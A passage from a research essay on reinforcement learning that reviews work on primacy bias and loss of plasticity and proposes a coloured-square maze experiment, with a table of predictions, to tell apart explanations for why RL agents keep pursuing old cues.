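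Primacy bias can also come from the past experiences an agent stores and trains on. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that resetting an agent's network several times didn't remove the bias, because older experiences still dominated the replay buffer. Such an agent might keep returning to an old cue because it is still learning from old rewards.

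Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that many measures correlate with loss of plasticity but that its causal mechanisms remain unclear. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that it was most pronounced early in training in three simulated control tasks, so it is relevant even to short experiments.

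Two findings suggest ways to test whether plasticity loss explains a persistent goal. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can stay plastic when their task changes gradually, whereas most earlier research used abrupt changes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn new features. If an old goal remained just as strong after gradual task changes or a renewed increase in the learning rate, plasticity loss would be a poor explanation for it.

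A general loss of plasticity should slow learning about everything, so it can't easily explain a bias towards one colour. Primacy bias is harder to rule out, since it can favour specific early cues. But if early experience alone is enough to cause the bias, agents should keep favouring cues that were common early in training, even those that brought little or no reward.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

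Researchers could test these explanations by combining the coloured-circle design with Brown and Young's mazes. In the first stage, each maze would contain one square, red or blue equally often, and reaching it would end the episode. One colour would give a reward of 1 and the other 0.2. Each step in these mazes carries a penalty of 0.1, so even the lower-reward square would be worth reaching, and a trained agent should see and select both colours about equally often. The researchers would check that it did, and swap the colours' values for half of the agents. A comparison group would receive rewards of 1 and 0.2 at random, regardless of colour.

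In the second stage, the agent would earn a reward only by reaching a black ring. Red and blue squares would still appear, but reaching one would neither earn a reward nor end the episode. The agent would keep learning throughout, without any stored experiences from the first stage.

The researchers would then take three kinds of measurement at regular intervals:

- **Choice.** They would count visits to the squares. In episodes where the agent went to the ring without visiting a square, they would also count the extra steps it took when a square of each colour was near its route.
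- **Saliency.** They would measure how much the actor and the critic each depended on each square, using a fixed set of images. They would also delete the squares and see whether the agent's moves changed.
- **New learning.** They would make copies of the network and train each to predict a neutral event, such as which of two doors will open, from a red, blue or green square. Green would be new to the agent. They would count how many examples each copy needed.

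Measurements would be most informative once the agent no longer preferred either colour and its critic predicted the same return for both, because the explanations predict different results at that point. Any remaining difference between the colours could not be due to their current value.

| Explanation | Detours and saliency | New learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-shaped salience | Greater for the colour that paid more | Faster for the colour that paid more |
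| Shortcut learning | No difference between red and blue | No difference between red and blue |
| Fixed availability | Greater for the same colour, whichever paid more | Faster for the same colour, whichever paid more |
| Gradient starvation | No difference once the colours stop predicting reward | No difference, because each colour appears alone |
| Primacy bias from exposure | Greater for red and blue than for green | Red and blue differ from green, but not from each other |
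| Loss of plasticity | No difference between colours | Slower for every colour than in a new network |

If the agent took detours around the high-reward colour but did not learn new things about it any faster, it might just have kept an old movement habit. If it learned faster but took no detours, reward would have made the colour easier to learn about without making it distracting.

Agents trained in the same way can differ greatly by chance, so the experiment would need many of them. If the effect were as small as the average in people, about 0.35 standard deviations, it would take 64 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by the approximation used earlier for the human experiments. Brown and Young trained far more agents than that.
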